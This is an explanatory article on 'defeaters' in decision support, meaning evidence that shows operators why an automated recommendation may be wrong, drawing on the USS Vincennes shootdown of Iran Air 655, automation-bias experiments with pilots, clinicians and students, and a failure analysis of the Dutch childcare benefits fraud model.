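# Defeaters in Decision Support: Showing Operators the Evidence Against an Automated Recommendation

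## What a defeater is, and why operators miss conflicting evidence

A decision support system is software or equipment that gives recommendations to a person making a decision. A recommendation may be an alarm, a label, a risk score or a written suggestion. Radiologists, pilots, tax officials and air-defence crews use these systems, all of which make mistakes. A defeater is information that gives the operator, the person who has to decide, a reason to doubt a particular recommendation. It may point to a different answer or show that the system is unreliable in the case at hand. The term comes from philosophy, and in the 2020s a few researchers have proposed building defeaters into decision support systems.

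One of their main examples is a 1988 accident in which evidence against the fatal judgement was already on board the ship.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner near the Strait of Hormuz, killing 290 people. The cruiser carried Aegis, the most advanced air-defence system of its day, and was in a gun battle with Iranian speedboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first radar detection and the decision to fire. For most of that time the crew believed the aircraft was an F-14 fighter.

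The belief that Flight 655 was an F-14 began with a signal from a transponder, which answers a radio query with a code so that ships can tell friend from foe. Flight 655 was answering in Mode III, which civilian aircraft use. Early in the flight, the operator who queried it also received a single reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. He announced an F-14. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) gives a likely explanation. The operator had set the equipment's range gate, the band of distances from which it accepts replies, on the area of Bandar Abbas. The gate did not follow the aircraft he had selected, so he had to move it by hand as the airliner flew away from the airport. If he left it in place, the equipment could pick up a reply from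 a military aircraft on the airfield, and atmospheric conditions that morning carried signals unusually far. The reviewing officers thought this plausible but could not verify it.

The published flight schedule listed Flight 655 to Dubai every Sunday and Tuesday, and 3 July was a Sunday. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the US Navy's history office, reports that the officer coordinating air defence had a sailor check the schedule, and the sailor found no such flight. The room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and the airliner had left 27 minutes late.

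The aircraft's altitude also suggested an airliner rather than an attacking fighter, because Flight 655 climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. Yet in the last minutes the captain heard that it was descending and speeding up. The large screens he and his senior officers watched could not show altitude in real time. Smaller consoles could, and one was directly in front of the captain's air-defence adviser. General George Crist, who headed the US command for the region, wrote that a quick look at this console would have shown the aircraft climbing.

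Explanations for the false report of descent differ. The Navy sent a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who pointed to stress and to "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack interpret incoming data to fit that expectation. According to Cox, the captain asked about the aircraft by a track number that the computer had since reassigned to a distant US Navy jet, which was descending.

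A nearby frigate, USS Sides, was tracking the same airliner. Its commander saw a steady climb and no F-14 radar emissions, and concluded that it was a civilian flight. He kept this to himself because he assumed that Vincennes, with its better radar, had a better picture.

### Rebutting and undercutting

The schedule and the climb are rebutting defeaters, which are evidence that the recommendation is false. An aircraft that matches a scheduled passenger flight and climbs like one is probably not an attacking fighter, even if the screen labels it as one. The misplaced range gate is an undercutting defeater, which is evidence that the system's output is a poor guide in this case. It meant that the Mode II reply might have come from somewhere else and so was weak evidence about this aircraft, but it gave no information about the aircraft itself.

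The difference matters to a designer because it affects what the operator falls back on after accepting the defeater. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the findings and argued that the range gate error was not critical. Without the F-14 label, he wrote, the contact would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. His conclusion about the captain is open to dispute, but his logic was right. An undercutting defeater removes a reason without replacing it, so the operator returns to the default, which was to assume hostility on a warship under fire and might be to pay the claim in a benefits office.

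Rebutting defeaters point to an answer, with varying force. Crowe gave the climb little weight, since an aircraft nine miles off at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Crist thought that the false report of a descent "may have been pivotal". The schedule was probably the strongest evidence on the ship, and the 27-minute delay weakened even that. Defeaters can also mislead. The airliner was inside a civilian air corridor, which suggests a civilian flight, but Crowe pointed out that an attacker might choose a corridor for that reason. A defeater lowers the confidence an operator should have in a recommendation, but the recommendation may still be right. Putting numbers on this is part of setting the threshold at which a defeater appears.

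Crowe also recommended that the Navy consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens, so that commanders would not have to shift their attention between displays. In effect, he was asking for a rebutting defeater in the operator's line of sight.

### Where the framework comes from

John Pollock, an American philosopher who studied knowledge and justified belief, distinguished rebutting from undercutting to describe how good reasons for a belief can lose their force. His stock example is an object that looks red to someone who then learns that a red light is shining on it. The object may still be red, but its looking red is no longer much of a reason to think so.

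Stefan Buijsman and Herman Veluwenkamp, also philosophers, applied the idea to system design in *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong* (2023). They start from the concept of epistemic dependence, which an operator has on a system when the operator cannot easily check its outputs by independent means. Dependence comes in degrees, and it can arise even when the means of checking exist. Recruiters who use HireVue, a company whose software scores recorded job interviews, could watch the recordings, but they rarely have time and so rely on the score.

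A more extreme case comes from the Dutch tax agency, which used an algorithm to label applications for childcare benefits as possible fraud. An official made the final decision on whether to treat an applicant as suspect, and was meant to catch errors. But managers had deliberately kept the official's information to a minimum. At this first stage the official saw only the label, and so had no evidence that could reveal a mistake. The algorithm wrongly labelled many people with dual nationality, and the affair helped to bring down the Dutch cabinet in 2021.

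Neither a track record nor a transparent algorithm solves this problem. An operator can learn from a track record how often to expect an error, but it gives little help in deciding whether a particular output is wrong. Transparency helps more, but Buijsman and Veluwenkamp describe a case where it is not enough. If an algorithm chooses between two answers by flipping a coin, an operator can understand it completely and, with no other information, still have only the result of the coin flip to go on. The operator also needs evidence from outside the algorithm.

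They also tie the proposal to a debate about when it is proper to act on a belief. Some philosophers hold that one should act only on what one knows. On that view, an operator who acts on a false output has broken the rule, even if nobody would blame the operator for it. Others require only justified belief, so on their view an operator who follows a generally reliable system does nothing wrong when it fails. A defeater matters on both views because seeing it reduces the operator's justification for following the system. An operator who never sees it remains justified in following a false output, which puts much of the responsibility on whoever decides what appears on the screen.

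They advise borrowing failure analysis from engineering by listing the ways the system can go wrong (they name five) and looking for information that would reveal each. They acknowledge that adding defeaters makes the operator less dependent on the main algorithm but still dependent on the larger arrangement of people and machines that produces the defeaters. For example, a tax official who cannot check a fraud label may be no more able to check a warning about it.

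### Automation bias

Dependence explains why operators cannot see an error when they have no contrary evidence within reach, but not why they miss contrary evidence that is available. This failure is usually called automation bias, which means using automated output as a substitute for seeking and weighing other available evidence. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) traces this account to Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues, who studied airline pilots in the 1990s and distinguished two errors.

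A commission error is acting on a wrong cue. In a simulated engine fire, an automated checklist recommended shutting down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of the pilots did so, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. A quarter of pilots using a traditional checklist made the same mistake. An omission error is failing to act because the system raised no alarm, as when a pilot on autopilot misses a slow drift in altitude that the altimeter shows. A defeater attached to a recommendation can address commission errors but not omission errors, because when the system raises no alarm there is no recommendation to attach it to.

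Researchers still disagree about why this happens. One explanation is that people try to save effort, and following an automated cue takes less attention than looking around. The other is that operators believe the machine is better than it is. An operator who is saving effort may never look at the contrary evidence, while one who trusts the machine too much may look at it and follow the machine anyway. Whether showing more evidence will help therefore depends partly on which explanation applies. Conditions that make the bias worse in either case include heavy workload, time pressure, and a system that recommends a specific action instead of supporting the operator's own analysis. Experience does not reliably protect against the bias. Wrong suggestions from a decision aid made radiologists of every experience level less accurate at reading mammograms, and in one of Mosier's studies the experienced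 pilots made more omission errors than the inexperienced ones.

Following a wrong output counts as automation bias only if contrary evidence was accessible, which Jovchevski and colleagues define as evidence that someone trained for the role could recognise with proper effort. Evidence that exists but is too hard to obtain, because of poor design or an impossible workload, does not count. By this test the Vincennes is a mixed case. The altitude on the adviser's own console was accessible, if anything was during those minutes. The schedule, which had to be read in the dark and across time zones, perhaps was not. The officers also were not really trusting the machine. Crowe found that Aegis had performed as designed and collected accurate data; it was never meant to identify types of aircraft. A person attached the F-14 label after misreading where a signal came from, and other people repeated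 it. The captain's adviser testified that he had reacted to colleagues he knew to be reliable. The accident therefore illustrates well what a defeater is, but it is weaker evidence about how people treat automated advice.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Automation bias describes how an operator reaches a decision, while over-reliance and under-reliance describe how the decision turns out. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. Over-reliance can occur without any bias. The Dutch official who followed a wrong fraud label, for example, had no contrary evidence to neglect. Research on under-reliance, some of it under the name "algorithm aversion", has found that people who have watched an algorithm make a mistake tend to avoid it afterwards, even when it does better than they do.

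A display that makes people doubt a system can reduce over-reliance (accepting wrong recommendations) but increase under-reliance (rejecting right ones), and the result can be worse decisions overall. Suppose an aid gives 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 90 are right. An operator who accepts them all makes 90 correct decisions and over-relies ten times. Now suppose that warnings lead the operator to reject eight of the ten wrong recommendations, but also 15 of the right ones. The operator then over-relies only twice, but the number of correct decisions falls to 83.

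### What does not count as a defeater

Several other features of decision aids resemble defeaters but work differently. An explanation shows how the system arrived at its output, for instance by listing the factors that weighed most. This doesn't in itself give operators a reason to doubt the output, and it can make them trust the system more. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues told people that an automated aid had made twice as many errors as they had, and then explained why it might err. The explanation raised their trust in the aid.

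An explanation acts as a defeater when it exposes a bad reason for the recommendation. Suppose an image classifier labels a video clip "cat", and a heat map of the pixels that most influenced it highlights the grass. The animal may still be a cat, but the label is now poor evidence for it, so the heat map is an undercutting defeater. (A separate detector that picks up barking on the soundtrack would be a rebutting one.) The heat map works as a defeater only because the operator knows that grass is not evidence of a cat. A benefits official who learns that "age" weighed heavily in a fraud score may not know whether it should have, and so may be unable to tell whether the explanation undercuts the score.

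General warning labels fail for a different reason. A reminder under every answer that the system can make mistakes applies equally to right and wrong answers, so it doesn't help the operator tell them apart. At most it lowers trust in all of them, which would replace over-reliance with under-reliance. By contrast, a notice that the algorithm is less accurate for a group this applicant belongs to bears on the specific case and counts as an undercutting defeater.

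Some interfaces withhold the recommendation until the operator has made a first judgement, or make the operator wait. Researchers call these designs cognitive forcing functions. According to *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), they change when or how much of the advice appears, while designs that cast the AI as devil's advocate change the evidence it provides. A pause may give operators time to find a defeater, but it does not show them one.

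Jovchevski and colleagues use the term Reflection Machines for programs that question operators about a recommendation before they act on it. A question like "Have you considered an alternative?" is not a defeater, because it adds no information. But some of these programs also point out inconsistencies in a patient's data, which gives the clinician a defeater.

### Has anyone tested it?

The framework began as a philosophical proposal, and Buijsman and Veluwenkamp ran no experiment. They supported it with studies of related displays, such as signals that an input is unlike the training data, and left open how strong a defeater should be before the system shows it. Nobody seems to have tested defeaters on operators under that name since. Jovchevski and colleagues, including Buijsman, recommended defeaters again in April 2026, also without a trial. They expect defeaters to make a system's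 limits more noticeable, but accept that too many could overload operators or become a formality that people click through. They leave the right balance to research in each field.

The nearest test of defeaters is a study of "evaluative AI", a proposal to stop giving recommendations and instead show people the evidence for and against each hypothesis, so that they can weigh it themselves. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, tested this in a behavioural experiment and found no significant improvement in decisions. Participants engaged little with the evidence. The result doesn't apply directly to defeaters, which accompany a recommendation and, if designed well, appear only when something is wrong. Still, it casts doubt on the idea that displaying contrary evidence is enough to improve decisions.

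## Deciding whether more conflicting evidence will help

Kornowicz's experiment gave participants the evidence for and against each hypothesis, but they made little use of it. Showing contrary evidence improves a decision only if the operator takes it in, believes it and can act on it. Before building a defeater, a designer therefore needs to find out why operators accept wrong recommendations. Some never look at the evidence that would have corrected them, while others look but follow the system anyway, or have neither the time nor the permission to do anything else.

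### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation bias. In weak automation bias, the operator follows the recommendation without consulting accessible evidence that contradicts it. In strong automation bias, the operator consults that evidence and still follows the recommendation. The researchers regard weak bias as a kind of negligence, which fits the idea that people save effort. They attribute strong bias to excessive trust and call it deference, meaning that the operator treats a judgement as more credible simply because of its source.

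Weak and strong bias need different designs. Where bias is weak, the evidence is probably too far away or too tedious to check, and moving it next to the recommendation could be enough. Admiral Crowe's suggestion for the large screens on the Vincennes was of this kind. Where bias is strong, the operator already has the evidence, so showing it again in larger type gives no new reason to change course. An undercutting defeater may work better because it concerns how much to trust this particular output. Jovchevski and colleagues expect defeaters to reduce both types of bias, but this is much more speculative for strong bias.

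An operator who never looked at the conflicting evidence and one who looked at it but deferred to the recommendation both press "accept", so researchers cannot tell them apart from a log of decisions. The most useful experiments therefore recorded more than the final decision.

### Evidence that operators never consulted

The pilots who shut down the wrong engine on the advice of an automated checklist could have checked that advice against their instruments. In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) blamed the way a checklist can replace the instruments. They tested two kinds of electronic checklist against paper, and compared crews who worked from the list with crews who worked from memory. They concluded that crews gather less information when they rely on the checklist for the state of the aircraft instead of checking its systems directly. Working from memory also reduced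 the information crews gathered, so the computer was only part of the problem.

Skitka's report to NASA, in *Automation*, gives a cleaner comparison. She had 80 students operate a simple flight simulator, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended responses. She told this half that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. On six of the 100 events, the aid gave no prompt. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid recommended an action that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed these recommendations an average of 3.92 times, and nearly a quarter followed them all six times.

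These students underestimated the aid, guessing that its recommendations were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Effort therefore seems a better explanation than overrating the aid, since a joystick tracking task took up most of their attention. But Skitka did not record where they looked, so some may have seen the gauges and followed the aid anyway. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, against 83.7 for students without it.

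In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) ran a similar comparison with 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each student worked through nine patient cases in a simulated prescribing system, entering the listed drugs and leaving out any that would be dangerous. Every case contained one real prescribing error. The software flagged the error in three cases, did no checking in another three, and in the other three missed the error and raised an alert about a safe drug instead. The students knew that alerts were occasionally wrong and were told to check them against a drug reference built into the system.

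In the simpler cases, students missed the real error 46% of the time without alerts, 8% with correct alerts, and 79% with faulty software. False alerts had an even larger effect, raising the share of cases in which students left out the safe drug from 3% without alerts to 69%. Neither interruptions nor longer drug lists changed these effects significantly.

Jovchevski and colleagues treat this as weak bias, arguing that people who follow wrong alerts check less. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier studies for that link, but they do not report which of their own students opened the drug reference. Many of the reasons students gave for overriding false alerts mentioned the reference, and one student wrote that it listed no interaction. A defeater that showed the relevant entry beside the alert would probably have reached some of the students who never opened the reference, but it could not have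 helped with errors the software missed.

### Evidence that operators looked at without taking in

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch found in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012) that some people open the right information and still err. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule while an automated aid diagnosed its faults. Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, so the log recorded which readings each student had opened.

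In the first experiment the aid gave 42 students 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Eighteen students followed the wrong diagnosis, even though the researchers had explicitly warned them to check. Of the 14 students working without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. Eleven of the 18 students who followed the aid had opened every reading they needed to spot the error. The students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading once the readings stopped fitting the diagnosis, while those who missed it kept to their normal pace.

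In the second experiment, with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the aid's wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had been. Of the eleven students who accepted it, six had not opened all the readings. Four had opened them all but could not report them correctly, and three of these remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when the flow was much lower. The remaining student knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway, and could give no clear reason.

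The four who looked without seeing fit neither definition well, because they consulted the evidence, as in strong bias, but never became aware of the conflict. Placing the raw readings closer to the diagnosis would have helped them little, since they had already opened the readings. A defeater that stated the conflict might have worked, for example "This diagnosis predicts normal nitrogen flow. The flow is low." Manzey and colleagues did not test such a message, but their results suggest that a defeater should compare the diagnosis with the readings for the operator, and that counting clicks is a poor way to measure whether operators have checked a diagnosis.

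Letting operators see the aid fail is a possible remedy that needs no display. In an experiment with 88 students, half saw the aid fail once at the start of their session. At the end, two of these 44 followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen a failure. Students who had seen one kept checking thoroughly even after their trust in the aid had recovered. The numbers are small, and the experiment lasted only hours, so the effect may fade over months of work. Lyell and colleagues count exposure to failures among the remedies that have had little success.

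Classroom training looks less promising. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received language-model advice containing deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the harm.

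### Evidence that operators saw and discounted

Strong bias is hard to observe because the researcher has to know what the operator believed before seeing the recommendation. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) recorded this in *Stuck on Suggestions* by asking 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that one kind of DNA test requires.

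In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, an expert switched to the AI's side of the line. Twenty-nine of these switches corrected a mistake, and 38 (about 7% of all aided estimates) replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Yet the AI helped on average, as the experts' estimates were about 12 percentage points from the truth with it and about 14 without it.

Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 harmful switches as strong bias, but there are two reasons for caution. First, nobody repeated the task without the AI, so some of the switches may be ordinary inconsistency between two estimates made two weeks apart, in a task where experts often disagree. Second, deferring may be rational for an operator who is unsure, as Jovchevski and colleagues discuss at length. Suppose that on hard yes-or-no cases a pathologist is right 60% of the time and the aid 85%, and that their errors are unrelated. The two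 will disagree in 43% of cases, and the aid will be right in 79% of those disagreements. A pathologist with only a personal impression to go on should usually defer to the aid.

They reply that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system's abilities warrant, however confident the operator feels. In their example, a loan officer thinks an applicant with irregular income is probably creditworthy, but isn't confident. A scoring system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data contain too few people with this kind of income, but accepts the label anyway because the system has usually been right. This officer holds an undercutting defeater and ignores it, so calling the officer biased seems fair. The reply works less well for the pathologists, who had no comparable reason to distrust the AI on a particular image. They lacked information about which estimates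 were likely to be wrong, which a defeater could supply.

Wrong suggestions misled radiologists of every experience level in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. The 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Every reader could see the image, which contained the contrary evidence, so lack of access was hardly the problem. But these figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so part of the gap reflects help from the right ones. The researchers also made errors far more common than they are in clinical systems, so the results can't be used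 to estimate how often wrong suggestions mislead radiologists in clinics.

It is unclear how much labelling advice as AI affects whether people follow it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a trust game in which participants used another player's record to judge whether that player would cooperate. Among those who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% cooperated when advice labelled as AI encouraged it. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect. Sánchez, however, cites an experiment in which identical wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether it came from an AI or a human expert. Designers probably shouldn't expect much from relabelling the source.

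### Accountability

An organisation might hope to correct weak bias without a new display by making operators answerable for their decisions. The evidence is mixed. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights and found that imposing accountability made no significant difference to their performance. Performance was related instead to whether pilots felt accountable. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, which describes parallel experiments with students and airline pilots, reports that people who saw themselves as accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But this is a correlation, and careful people may both check more and feel more responsible. If so, telling a careless operator to be accountable would change little.

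According to *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), Skitka and colleagues had more success with flight simulations in which participants were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Lyell and colleagues list the same work among remedies that achieved little. In Kupfer and colleagues' own experiment, people shortlisted job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Participants who learned beforehand that the system could make errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly, but those reminded of their responsibility for the decision did not. It is encouraging for designers that information about the system did more than a reminder of responsibility, although a general warning before the task is weaker than a defeater about a particular applicant.

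### Access, authority and capacity

An operator may notice and believe a defeater but still be unable to use it. *Design for Operator Contestability* (Veluwenkamp and Buijsman, 2025) sets two conditions for contesting a recommendation. The operator needs access to the reasons that bear on the decision, and the authority and mental capacity to act on them. A display can provide access, but authority depends on the organisation, and mental capacity depends on the workload, which a new display may increase.

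Jovchevski and colleagues give two examples of missing authority. In a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many did not think that tools for predicting reoffending were particularly reliable but preferred to use them because this lowered the professional risk of their decisions. In the United States, doctors who prescribe against the recommendations of NarxCare, a system for monitoring controlled drugs, risk a reputation as overprescribers and even the loss of their licence. Neither group is biased towards the machine. More evidence that the tool is wrong would confirm what many of the judges and lawyers already suspect. The doctors would learn from it but would still face the same penalties for going against the tool.

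Operators' limited time is easier to overlook. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Radiologists feel a need to explain each mark to themselves, including the false ones, which takes time away from searching the rest of the image. A mammogram reader can therefore do worse with the software without trusting it at all, and the researchers found harmful effects even among readers who said they mistrusted it. Operators also have to explain each flag, so if they are already short of time, a flag on one case may lead to an error on another.

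### When to choose something else

A designer can settle much of this before building anything, by collecting cases in which operators accepted a wrong recommendation and working out what a defeater would have had to change. Showing defeaters is worthwhile if, in a good share of these cases, there was evidence against the recommendation that the operator had not already taken in, could understand, had time to read and could act on without penalty. The best way to judge whether operators had already taken in the evidence is probably to question them immediately after a simulated case about what they saw, as Manzey and colleagues did. Interviews weeks later would depend on memories that, in their experiment, were wrong within minutes.

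**Decisions made in seconds.** Rosbach and colleagues gave their experts a ten-second countdown on half of the images. Harmful switches occurred in 19 of 280 estimates both with and without the countdown, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with it and 19 without it. With so little time, an operator can't weigh new evidence against a recommendation. According to Alberdi and colleagues, aviation rules require pilots to treat every message from the traffic collision avoidance system as genuine and respond at once. Under a rule like that, contrary evidence belongs inside the system, where it can stop a false alert from appearing.

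In other cases the shortage of time is a choice. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza to produce lists of potential targets. They also discuss reports that analysts sometimes spent only seconds on each target. They argue that errors made this way are misuse of the system and not automation bias, because nobody could have verified the targets at that speed. If the reports are accurate, the analysts would not have had time to read a defeater either. They would have needed more staff or fewer cases per person before defeaters could help.

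When operators must give a written reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting it, accepting is the safe option. A defeater can help a little by giving the operator something to cite, but it is better to change the rule. Sánchez points out that a doctor may be liable either for following wrong advice or for rejecting right advice, and endorses the ethicist Daniel Sokol's proposal that doctors record their reasons whether they follow the advice or reject it. "The system recommended it" would not count as a reason. This makes the paperwork equal but also increases it, so it suits a few serious decisions better than many routine ones.

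**Tasks with no independent evidence.** The Dutch official who saw only a fraud label had nothing to compare it with. A rebutting defeater is impossible here until someone collects more information. An undercutting defeater may still be possible, such as a notice that the case is unlike those the system learned from, but it leaves the operator with the default and no way to improve on it. Sending the case to someone who can obtain the evidence would be better.

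A milder version of the problem arises when checking an answer takes as much work as producing one. Sánchez found one randomized trial of open-ended diagnosis in a search up to August 2026. Physicians with access to GPT-4, a 2023 language model, scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why the physicians gained so little, and current models are much stronger. Still, if the physicians were rejecting good advice because they couldn't tell it from bad, more reasons to doubt it would have made things worse.

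If operators already know the contrary evidence, see the conflict, and defer to the recommendation anyway, the designer can consider removing the recommendation and showing only the analysis behind it. In an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder, described by Manzey and colleagues, pilots dealt with ice on the aircraft. One aid identified the kind of icing, and another also recommended what to do. Both improved decisions when they were right. When they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, and did worst with the aid that recommended an action. In their first experiment, however, Manzey and colleagues found no significant difference between an aid that only gave a diagnosis and aids that also recommended or carried out the repair. A diagnosis is itself a recommendation in the sense used here, so removing only the advice about what to do may not be enough. Removing a recommendation also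 gives up its benefits, which in Skitka's experiment outweighed the errors.

Defeaters are little help when a system is wrong too often or misses too much. Sánchez reports an outside evaluation of a sepsis warning model that hundreds of US hospitals had already installed. The model missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Defeaters can't repair the missed cases, and attaching one to nearly nine alerts in ten would amount to telling staff to ignore the model. A hospital should improve such a model or switch it off. But improving it can make the remaining errors harder to catch, because, as Lyell and colleagues note, people are worse at catching the errors of highly accurate automation. Defeaters are therefore most useful when a system is good enough to keep and its remaining errors leave evidence that someone can find.

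## Listing the ways the system can be wrong

Designers have to know what kinds of error to expect before they can find the evidence those errors leave. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp recommend an engineering method for this called failure mode and effects analysis. Engineers list the ways a product or process could fail, estimate how likely each failure is and what it would cause, and choose a countermeasure. Many also score how hard each failure would be to notice. That score matters here because an error that operators already catch needs no defeater.

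Buijsman and Veluwenkamp give only an outline of how to apply the method to recommendations. In practice the work could go in this order:

1. Write down exactly what the recommendation claims, and what happens to people if the operator accepts it. "This application probably contains a mistake" and "this applicant is probably a fraudster" need different defeaters.
2. List the ways in which the claim could be false or badly supported. Past errors and the people who use the system are the best starting points, and the five failure types below help to find gaps.
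3. Estimate how often each failure happens, how much harm it does and to whom.
4. For each failure, work out what would look different in a case where it had happened, and who could see the difference.
5. Find out whether the system has already used that information.
6. Choose the countermeasure. If developers can repair the failure or hold back the recommendation, they should. Defeaters are for the failures that remain.
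7. Check that operators can reach the information under working conditions, and repeat the analysis when the system or its surroundings change.

The Vincennes, whose crew had contrary evidence on board but made no good use of it in time, shows why the last step matters.

### Five types of failure

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp sort errors into five types, mostly with machine-learning systems in mind.

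The simplest way the system can be wrong is inaccuracy. A classifier that is right on 90% of its test cases will get some ordinary cases wrong. Low certainty in an output is an undercutting defeater, and so is a sign that the system relied on something irrelevant, like the grass in the video labelled "cat". "Defeaters in Decision Support" also suggests keeping a log of the factors behind past errors. The operator should know if a new case has a combination of factors that misled the system before.

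A system may also receive data unlike its training data, because the developers' sample was unrepresentative or because the world has changed since. A signal that the input is unusual is an undercutting defeater. A change in the world may provide a rebutting defeater. Suppose a government starts a programme for job seekers with certain skills after developers have trained a model to estimate how employable people are. Having those skills is now a reason to think that a low estimate is wrong.

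Missing features are relevant facts that the system has no field for. Some US employment services estimated employability from occupation, education, employment history and county. The estimate will be too low for someone who has learned to program at home if "education" covers only school degrees, and too high for someone whose caring duties leave few hours for work. An official is unlikely to spot either omission, so Buijsman and Veluwenkamp want the person affected to be able to supply the missing fact.

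A hiring system is biased, for example, when it rejects a woman after recommending a man with the same qualifications. The earlier recommendation is then a reason to doubt the later one. Designers can also run a counterfactual check by changing only a protected attribute, such as gender or nationality, to see whether the output changes.

Spurious correlations are statistical links in the data that reflect no real dependency. One example is a 2016 system that was claimed to predict criminality from photographs of faces. The lack of any scientific basis for such a link undercuts all of the system's outputs, so knowing about it doesn't help an operator tell good outputs from bad ones. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp see no tool for detecting this failure and advise consulting the scientific literature before building the system.

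| Failure | What would reveal it | Type of defeater | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain inaccuracy | Low certainty, irrelevant factors, or a combination that caused past errors | Undercutting | Developers, staff who log errors |
| Plain inaccuracy | An independent source that gives a different answer | Rebutting | Another system or register |
| Data unlike the training data | An unusual input, or a known change since training | Undercutting | Developers, front-line staff |
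| Data unlike the training data | A fact that has become evidence for a different answer | Rebutting | Front-line staff, other agencies |
| Missing features | A relevant fact that the system has no field for | Rebutting | The person affected |
| Bias | An output that changes with a protected attribute, or differs from that for a matching case | Undercutting (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp say rebutting) | Developers, auditors |
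| Spurious correlation | No scientific support for the link | Undercutting, for every output | Outside experts, before anyone builds the system |

The disagreement over bias in the table comes from applying a formal test that Buijsman and Veluwenkamp themselves quote from the philosopher Kotzen. Let H be the claim, E the evidence for it (here the system's output) and D the defeater. D is rebutting if p(H | E and D) < p(H | E) and also p(H | D) < p(H). The second condition means that D would lower the claim's probability even for someone who had never seen the output. D is undercutting if E confirms H less strongly once D is known. Kotzen prefers to measure confirmation by the logarithm of p(E | H) / p(E | not H), which compares how often the output appears when the claim is true and when it is false.

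The flight schedule meets the second condition for a rebutting defeater because it makes a fighter less likely whatever the screen shows. The result of a counterfactual check does not meet this condition. Learning that a fraud label depends on nationality gives someone who has not seen the label no evidence that the person is honest. It only makes the label weaker evidence of fraud.

Jovchevski and colleagues think rebutting defeaters are better suited to countering automation bias because they show the operator contrary evidence or another interpretation. In their example, a system diagnoses Condition A from a scan, and the display adds laboratory values and symptoms that fit Condition B better. Rebutting defeaters are harder to obtain, though, because most of them require a source outside the system.

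### The Dutch childcare benefits model

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp apply the method to the Dutch tax agency's algorithm, parts of which they had to reconstruct. Readers can check their assumptions against two official documents. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* is the Dutch data protection authority's report on the agency's use of nationality. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021) is a letter in which the state secretary for finance explained the model to parliament.

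Dutch parents receive the benefit in advance and the agency calculates the final amount later, so an unnoticed mistake can become a large debt. From April 2013 to November 2019, the agency ran the model every month before it paid. The model gave new and changed applications a score from 0 to 1 for the risk of mistakes, using several dozen indicators such as income, number of children and the distance between home and childcare provider. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Officials manually checked the applications with the highest scores, and the number they checked depended on how many staff were available.

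The officials saw neither the score nor the reason for it. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp describe an official who decides whether to investigate based only on a label ("suspicious" or "not suspicious"). In the ministry's account, the selection was automatic, and an official then checked the application against the legal requirements. By then the agency had already delayed payment of the new benefit or requested increase. If this account is right, showing the official a defeater could have shortened the delay, but the agency could have prevented it only by looking for defeaters before selecting the application.

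Buijsman and Veluwenkamp propose four main sources of defeaters. Comparing them with the official documents shows how much a designer needs to know about a system before choosing any.
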